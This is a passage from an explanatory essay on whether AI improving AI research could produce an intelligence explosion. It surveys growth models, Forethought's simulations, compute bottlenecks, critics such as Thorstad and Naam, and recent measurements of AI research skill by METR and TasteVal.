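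Growth can reach infinity in the stepwise version only if the generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a process in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. But however fast the designers think, manufacturing a new kind of chip and running a training run still take time.

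Ord concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, and that the period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the loop. Progress could still be very fast. A system that went from 1 to 1,806 in four generations of six months each would have transformed AI in two years.

Ord also points out that, because A measures efficiency, the standard model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same chips do more and more work of the same quality, and not strictly a growth in intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also look for ways to make their successors more intelligent, but nobody has a good model of that. On its own, the formula leads to the enormous fleet of ordinary experts, with its problems of shared errors and indivisible work.

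### Forethought's simulations

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed published attempt to put numbers into the model. Its simulations start on the day that an AI company can automate all of its research. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They also assume that the company's computing power stays fixed from then on, and that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

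They then draw values at random for the main unknown quantities and run the model many times:

| Quantity | Range | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | About 10 factors of ten |

Nine hundred times the labour speeds up progress only about eightfold because the extra researchers hinder one another and have no more computing power for experiments than before. A simple version of the model gives a speed-up of 15, and surveys of AI researchers imply between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

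Their estimate of r involves a good deal more judgement. They start with data on computer vision, where software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They make five adjustments:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models;
- up to 4, for improvements that developers make after the main training;
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would no longer grow;
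- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get bigger computers on which to try new ideas;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

Progress accelerates only if the estimate is above 1, and several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1 and 1.2. Without the initial doubling for more capable models, for example, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the first jump at only about 60 per cent.

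They measure AI progress in years at the recent pace. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that the explosion produces at least three years of progress within one year, and a 40 per cent chance that it does so within four months. For ten years of progress, they estimate the chances at about 20 per cent within one year and about 10 per cent within four months. They attribute half of recent progress to better software and half to more computing power, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements.

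Most of the three-year result comes from the initial jump rather than from the feedback loop. If software improved at eight times its recent pace for a year, without accelerating, that would be eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, each of the first few doublings is only about 3 per cent shorter than the one before. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so an r that begins at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require both distant limits and returns that stay high for most of the way, a combination they think is plausible but unlikely.

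Three years of progress separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write a passable paragraph, from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden also describe what six years of progress might bring, using a rough conversion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company would go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap between these new AI researchers and the best human experts would be about three times the gap between the best experts and the median expert. That would put the AIs far past the smartest-human threshold in AI research, and perhaps in other fields that depend on similar skills.

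Davidson and Houlden forecast a slower transition than Bostrom, who thought it could take days or weeks. Their forecast is also somewhat slower than the one in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025. They give roughly a 20 per cent chance to an explosion faster than that scenario's median. They say their exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they are fairly confident that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as now unless someone discovers a radically new approach to AI.

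### Chip design and chip production

AI could improve hardware as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps to make more of them. All three increase the amount of AI labour available for the next round, but at very different speeds. A company can use improved software for research almost immediately, whereas *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

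A software explosion is therefore likely to come first, if it comes at all, because it can run on chips that a company already has. If it stops, the slower loops could still continue. Loops that would each slow down alone can also accelerate together. Suppose that the supply of AI labour depends on the efficiency of software multiplied by the efficiency of chips, and that r is 0.7 for software research and 0.5 for chip research, too low for either loop to keep accelerating by itself. If AI does both kinds of research, each field also gets the extra labour the other creates. In this simple case the two values add up to 1.2, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

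In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an economy with many connected fields of research. Their model has a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes researchers in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, the equations diverge within six years once AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the research in other sectors.

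The figure of 5 per cent is surprisingly low and suggests that a software loop needs little help from outside. But the simulation is simple, and the limits that Ord describes apply to its infinity as much as to any other. The economists also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough, but the model cannot settle whether they would be.

AI could also greatly speed up research without improving itself. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even if computing power stops growing and AI never improves its own software, because a huge number of artificial researchers would be working in other fields.

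### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he rejects the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. Even an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most advocates have faster growth in mind.

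Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, from 1971 to 2014 only by steadily increasing their research effort, as research productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad adds that using AI systems as researchers won't remove the difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

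He is right about that, but the growth model already includes the difficulty, as β. His chip example even gives a high value for r. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so r is about 5. If more efficient chips had automatically supplied the effort for the next round, progress would have accelerated sharply. But that effort included a great deal of expensive equipment, which even a brilliant AI researcher can't produce by thinking.

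Bottlenecks and physical limits are good reasons to expect the loop of AI improving AI to slow down eventually, but they don't show that it would slow down soon. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates heat that is hard to remove. Under Amdahl's law, making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. But that is still slightly more than the immediate jump in Davidson and Houlden's central case, which is enough to fit several years of progress into one. The most important open question here is how much fixed computing power holds back the loop.

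Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially.

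Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so if the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad could fairly reply that advocates should then say which scale they mean and why it matters. The efficiency version of the model avoids this problem because it requires each doubling of efficiency to yield twice as many researchers, not researchers who are twice as clever.

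*Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) responds to recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis. It separates a weak version from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, it offers evidence from machine learning and its own growth model. This answers Thorstad's demand for evidence better than anything in Chalmers or Bostrom, because it replaces analogies with measurements, but it doesn't fully meet the demand. After a reader queried the draft's figures, Kirk-Giannini agreed to correct one 90 per cent range for r, which should have run from 0.82 to 2.42. That range includes values below 1, which mean that progress slows down. The data behind such ranges also cannot show whether returns would hold up over many factors of ten.

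The same reader disputed treating copies as additional researchers, which the model does whenever L grows with A. People bring different ideas and training to a laboratory, whereas copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer whom a company can duplicate at will. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that hires ordinary people has to accept weaker candidates as it grows. The reader granted that a few Avas might be worth as much as a few new engineers, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The experiments on errors among copies of one model support the reader, at least for present systems. In the growth model, this problem would lower λ and therefore r.

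Current evidence supports a burst of progress better than a long explosion. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth that continues over many factors of ten, because small losses add up over many rounds. They are much weaker against the possibility of three years of progress in one year, which would take only a single large jump.

### Does growth change at the smartest-human threshold?

In the growth model, the growth rate starts to behave differently when AI supplies a large part of the research labour, because better software leads to noticeably more research only at that point. The model does not refer to human ability, including that of the best human.

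The change can be gradual. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and AI that does the work of ten more. The first doubling of the AI's software adds the work of another ten, which increases the total by 1 per cent. After seven doublings the AI does the work of 1,280 people and has passed Bostrom's crossover. The next doubling increases the total by more than half. The AI workers could be of average quality throughout, and none would have to surpass the company's best scientist. Davidson and Houlden likewise define their automated researchers as equal to the people they replace.

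This example treats human and AI researchers as interchangeable. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the work left to humans will limit the pace, and most of the acceleration will come only once AI can do every task. The change would then be more abrupt, but it would still come from fully automating one field.

The lopsided system from the earlier comparison, which beats every human in nine fields out of ten, can start the loop if AI research is one of the nine, even though it fails in the tenth. If AI research is the tenth, the system might prove theorems and diagnose diseases better than anyone alive but contribute little to its own successor. The even system, at the 90th percentile in everything, does not surpass the best human in any field, yet it could automate most AI research.

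Surpassing the best humans does matter if progress depends heavily on a few people's judgement about which experiments to run. *AI 2027* estimates that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times as fast, and that an AI better than the best human researchers at every part of the job would make it 417 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden think their starting point is closer to the coder. If these estimates are even roughly right, how good the AI is at research has an enormous effect on the speed of the loop. But surpassing the best human AI researchers at their job is a much narrower achievement than outperforming the smartest humans at almost all cognitive work.

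The two events could still happen at about the same time. Davidson and Houlden expect the burst of progress to come just as AI is surpassing top humans in broad areas of science and engineering, so observers might mistakenly conclude that surpassing humans caused the burst. AI could surpass top humans without such a burst if governments banned the automation of AI research but allowed other work on AI to continue. Human researchers could then improve AI until it surpassed the best people in one field after another, and the growth formula would give no reason to expect progress to speed up.

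## What could slow or stop the loop

AI research depends on experiments, which take computing power however clever the researchers are. To test a new training method, researchers train one model with it and one without it, then compare the results. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might have to wait for computing time.

### Computing power for experiments

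Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α reflects the importance of computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

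If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed of progress approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that ceiling is

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Unlimited research labour would then speed up progress by a factor of at most 32. The table also shows the speed with 900 times today's labour, the amount Davidson and Houlden assume for the day a company automates its research.

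| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 900 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | No ceiling |

There is also no ceiling on the speed of progress for positive values of ρ. For negative values there is one, but progress may not stay there for long. As improvements get harder to find, each one takes more experiments, so a company with a fixed stock of chips slows down again.

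Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's case that computing power will be a tight limit. Epoch AI argued that experiments and insight probably complement each other, as labour and machinery do in much of the economy. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ therefore about −0.4. It concluded from that figure that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between about 2 and 100.

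Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to an intelligence explosion. Most of them come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several factors of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Most also cover only a short period, before firms have had time to reorganise, and longer-run estimates put ρ closer to zero. A workforce of fast-thinking AIs might reorganise within weeks.

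Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of these savings. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. But its judgement is based on a list of possible savings and conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the total savings.

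A better argument is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of labour. A sceptic can answer that methods which help small models may fail in large ones, so progress depends on *near-frontier* experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training runs. Better algorithms don't make these more plentiful if the company uses the efficiency gains to make its largest models more capable.

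Forethought replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway, so the number of near-frontier experiments can't have been a strict limit on progress. But AI companies also hired many researchers in those years, who may have made up for the shortage. It is unclear how much more progress they could have made with ever fewer experiments. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

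In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI companies themselves. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' purchases changed with prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, but the ratio should hardly change if the company needs the two in fixed proportions.

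Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they measured the second input. With raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means the two inputs substitute easily for each other and there is no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

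The same purchases can make computing power and researchers look like either substitutes or complements. Suppose the price of computing power halves, wages stay the same, and a company buys six times as much computing power per researcher. The company has shifted heavily toward the cheaper input, so the two look like substitutes. But suppose the largest models now also take ten times as much computing power to train. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much, and the company can run only 0.6 times as many per researcher. It is spending three times as much per researcher on fewer experiments, which suggests that it can't do without them.

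Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first has somewhat better data, but its σ fell to about zero when they added the size of training runs to the equation. It should have stayed the same if raw computing power were the right measure.

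Their equations also show that removing the ceiling does not guarantee an explosion. When σ is exactly 1, the returns to research (r) shrink in proportion to the weight of computing power. If that weight is two-thirds, only a third of r is left. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, 1.2, already includes two deductions for fixed computing power, which together divided the original figure by about 2.4. Dividing by 3 instead would give an r of about 0.94, and the loop would slow down from the start.

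Controlled experiments could narrow this down better than company accounts. Researchers have proposed assigning computing budgets at random to see how much a smaller budget slows progress, and testing whether improvements from small training runs still work in large ones, which is the main point in dispute over near-frontier experiments. The second test is expensive because it requires training runs at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford. A third proposal is to separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms, since a loop that improves only the algorithms would miss gains that came from data.

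### Ideas, data, energy and physical experiments

Thorstad cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues expect AI research to get harder too, but they compare the 18-fold rise with how fast an AI workforce could grow. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

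That slightly overstates the case, because part of the tenfold growth comes from bigger budgets. The same increase would take about 23 months with flat spending and about 32 months with no new chips. Chip makers took more than forty years to achieve it. A growing AI workforce could therefore more than offset the increasing difficulty of research for some time, at least in the parts of research that consist of thinking.

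Training data is a more immediate worry. Genewein and colleagues cite forecasts that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training a model on its own unfiltered output is a poor substitute and can make the model worse. But a developer can let a model use extra computation on a problem, keep the best results and train the next model on them. The version of AlphaGo that learnt by playing against itself improved this way. Simulations can also supply as much experience as a developer can pay for.

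These methods make up for a shortage of data but need more computing power. They work best where a program can tell good results from bad ones. A lack of data could therefore hold back AI in law or management long after it stops mattering in mathematics.

The supply of computing power is also limited. If spending on AI hardware started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, in seven and a half years. Investors will have to slow that growth well before then, and shortages of electricity, building sites or chip factories may slow it sooner. Engineers also struggle to move data between thousands of chips fast enough to keep them all busy.

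AI companies can pay for some of this growth from their revenue, and better algorithms get more out of existing chips. In principle, a software-only loop needs no new chips. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that algorithms have so far improved alongside steadily growing computing power, so nobody knows how well they would improve without it.

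Physical experiments are harder to speed up. An AI could suggest a new biological mechanism in seconds, but cells still take days to grow, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations can replace tests on new organisms. These delays slow medicine, materials science, and the chip-design and chip-production loops that Davidson and colleagues describe. AI software research avoids most of them because its experiments run on computers.

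### Can systems trained on human concepts form new ones?

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors at DeepMind, has proposed a more fundamental limit. He argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because only an agent with experience can connect symbols to physical reality. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learnt concepts such as force and causality from people who had worked them out by observing the world. If he is right, models can absorb and recombine what people know, perhaps with superhuman speed and memory, but they can't go far beyond it.

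Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no single person did so from that starting point either. Generations of scientists took more than two centuries to get there, with the help of new instruments and new mathematics.

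The mathematical results of 2026 count against a broad version of the hypothesis. If AI could only restate human knowledge, it could hardly have proved the Unique Games Conjecture or the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited AI with the main ideas behind their network algorithm. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that people posed all these problems using human concepts, and that a very long search through known techniques can find a proof without any new basic concept. If mathematicians begin to teach and reuse definitions that first appeared in an AI's proof, it will be hard to deny that AI can form concepts, at least in mathematics.

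A narrower version of the hypothesis survives, because it concerns concepts from raw observation, and a proof requires no observation. Researchers could test this version by training a model only on old texts, giving it raw measurements, and seeing whether it forms concepts the texts lack.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the loop might run for years before reaching the barrier. According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind current language models. A system that could only recombine existing ideas could still find many small changes. Genewein and colleagues add that large teams of these systems might go well beyond human level even if no single one did.

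### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) considers several of these brakes together. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

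Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each increase in AI ability speeds up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of acceleration yet.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), Naam argues that diminishing returns remain even if AIs do all the research and coding. He also thinks running more agents mostly produces answers faster and does less to solve harder problems, which fits the evidence on shared errors and coordination among copies.

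Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that the loop is much closer to the critical point than the chart shows. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which at 9 per cent a point would raise research productivity by about 41 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent or so needed for a self-sustaining loop.

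On these numbers, the return on each point would have to be about 1.7 times as high, far less than Naam's 5 to 10 times. The two comparisons may not measure the same thing, and Cunningham and colleagues describe theirs as back-of-the-envelope. They also find that the return has been rising recently, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, also considered bottlenecks in data, training and experiments in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks "overwhelming".

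Naam's last point, that progress shows no sign of acceleration, is now the weakest of the four. In November 2026, METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful and was about to go public. Smith adds that the assessment relies on Anthropic's internal measure of ability rather than the public index.

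If the estimate is right, it contradicts Naam on acceleration but not his main claim, because AI can double the pace of research once without making each later doubling arrive sooner. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also summarises, agree that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from unreliable sums to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In the essay that Smith quotes, he argues that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that results in both can be verified. Patel also takes some of the sceptics' concerns seriously. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning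 abilities and are less productive as a result.

His comparison leaves out how much computing power it takes to check a result. Lean can check a proof with relatively little, but a company may have to train a very large model to find out whether a training method works in the largest models. If small experiments predict large ones well, AI research may indeed follow the same path as mathematics. If they don't, AI researchers could produce thousands of promising ideas that their company cannot afford to test.

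### Regulation, accidents and competition

People could also slow the loop deliberately. Genewein and colleagues expect more pressure to do so if AI causes serious accidents, if criminals or governments misuse it, or if it takes over many people's jobs. Surveys they cite find strong public support for regulating AI, even when respondents are told that this would delay its benefits, and a significant share of AI researchers prefer slower progress. Governments already have some of the tools, such as mandatory testing, incident reports and extra duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. After a large, visible accident, they might go much further. Genewein and colleagues think more advanced systems could then become politically or commercially impossible, even if companies still had the technology and money to build them.

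How well a limit on computing power would work depends on the unresolved question about experiments. If ρ is around −1, a government that controls the supply of chips largely controls the pace of AI research. If ρ is close to zero, a company could keep improving its software on the chips it already has. Regulators would then also need to know what the company's AI systems were working on, which is much harder to inspect than the number of chips it owns.

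Competition makes it harder to slow down. A country that slows down alone may fall behind economically and militarily, and developers may move to places with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues cite the argument that competition favors countries that adopt powerful technology, whether or not it is good for their people, because the others lose influence or disappear. They call international coordination "elusive, perhaps unrealistic". Companies face similar pressure. According to a post that appears with Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that AI research by AI models is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell.

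Some people oppose a slowdown for reasons other than competition, arguing that it would delay advances in medicine and climate science. Competition is a weaker argument against slowing down if the danger is losing control of one's own systems, because a country that expects such an accident has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

### Delaying the transition or halting it

Most of these constraints would delay the transition without stopping it near human level. The points at which electricity or good ideas for improving software run short have no particular connection with human ability, and such shortages tend to make the next improvement harder rather than impossible. Even a tight limit on experiments mainly prevents progress from speeding up. As long as companies keep adding chips, AI can continue to improve at roughly its present pace and pass the best humans later.

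AI progress is more plausibly halted near human level where developers depend directly on people. They may need human writing, human concepts, or human experts to judge results because they lack good tests for superhuman work. This dependence did not stop machines from passing the best humans in chess and mathematics, because programs can judge the results. A lasting plateau is therefore most likely in fields such as statecraft or legal strategy, where programs cannot judge how good the work is.

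Two other things could halt progress at any level, including human level. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that large neural networks are the wrong method for general intelligence, in which case progress would stall until someone found a better one, perhaps with AI's help. A ban could also stop AI at whatever level governments chose, but only while every country with enough chips complied.

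The loop could also keep running while AI falls short of the best humans in many fields. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI rapidly gets better at the benchmarks used in AI research but not at the broader range of economically valuable work. An AI company's models could then improve explosively on its own tests but still do legal or management work less well than the best people.

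## How much AI research machines now do, and how soon forecasters expect superintelligence

A company short of computing power for experiments gains a lot from researchers who choose their experiments well. If one researcher needs ten hours on a chip to get a result and another needs twenty, hiring the first instead of the second is like doubling the company's supply of chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on this skill, which they call experimental research taste.

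### Machines that design experiments

TasteVal consists of eight open-ended tasks that resemble work at AI companies, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, then reads the results and decides what to try next. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code and runs it on a single chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing. The human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same computing time and the same AI programmer, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline.

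Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with an expert by taking the lower of their final scores and measuring how long the other took to reach it. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

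The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The uncertainty interval for the newer figure is 1.7 to 5 months, equivalent to a gain of between fivefold and 130-fold a year. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated.

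The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually flattens out. Suppose an expert improves quickly for ten hours and then slowly for another thirty. A slightly better model might reach the expert's final score in 15 hours, making it nearly three times as efficient, but finish only a little ahead. A company with too few chips would value that efficiency highly, but it is weaker evidence of whether AI can find things that people would have missed.

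Each task had only about three experts, so Opus 5.5 beat strong professionals but not necessarily the best in the world. The tasks also suited machines, because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. That drop is not statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the harder version. The experts were more careful to rule out luck. The strongest first measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

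None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives every researcher a problem, but the head of a laboratory has to choose one, and models seem to be weaker at choosing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement between humans. Because the test measures agreement, a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

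In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, an essay on a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic thinks that Claude already matches or surpasses people at writing code and running experiments, but that judging which research is worth doing is still clearly a job for humans.

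If progress depends heavily on choosing the right problems, a company could automate nearly all of its laboratory work and still advance only as fast as its best research managers can choose them. Nobody has measured how much this choice matters. A company that can run a hundred projects cheaply may not need to pick the right one in advance, as long as each is small enough to try.

### How long a task AI can finish

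METR measures how long a task AI can finish without help, based on the time a human expert takes to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed four times in five. The model may finish much sooner than the expert would.

The writer Benjamin Todd reports that most forecasters expected an 80 per cent horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but that models reached it in April (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

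The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has used time horizons to forecast when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. A leading AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and he lowered from three years to one the 80 per cent horizon that an Automated Coder would need.

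A rough calculation shows which of these changes matters more. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow from three hours by a factor of 667:

log₂(2,000 / 3) ≈ 9.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, that takes about 37 months from April 2026, until mid-2029. At 5.5 months per doubling, it takes until mid-2030. Raising the requirement from one year of work to three adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is a year earlier than a steady four-month doubling would give, so meeting it would require doublings to get shorter as AI improves.

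*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The forecasters have since added AI company revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers as guides.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the enlarged set contains few tasks that challenge the newest models. When a model solves nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting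 harder to measure.

All the tasks also involve software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart as a sign that AI could soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. A long horizon in software is weak evidence of how well AI would do at work where nobody can run a test to check the result.

### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster progress

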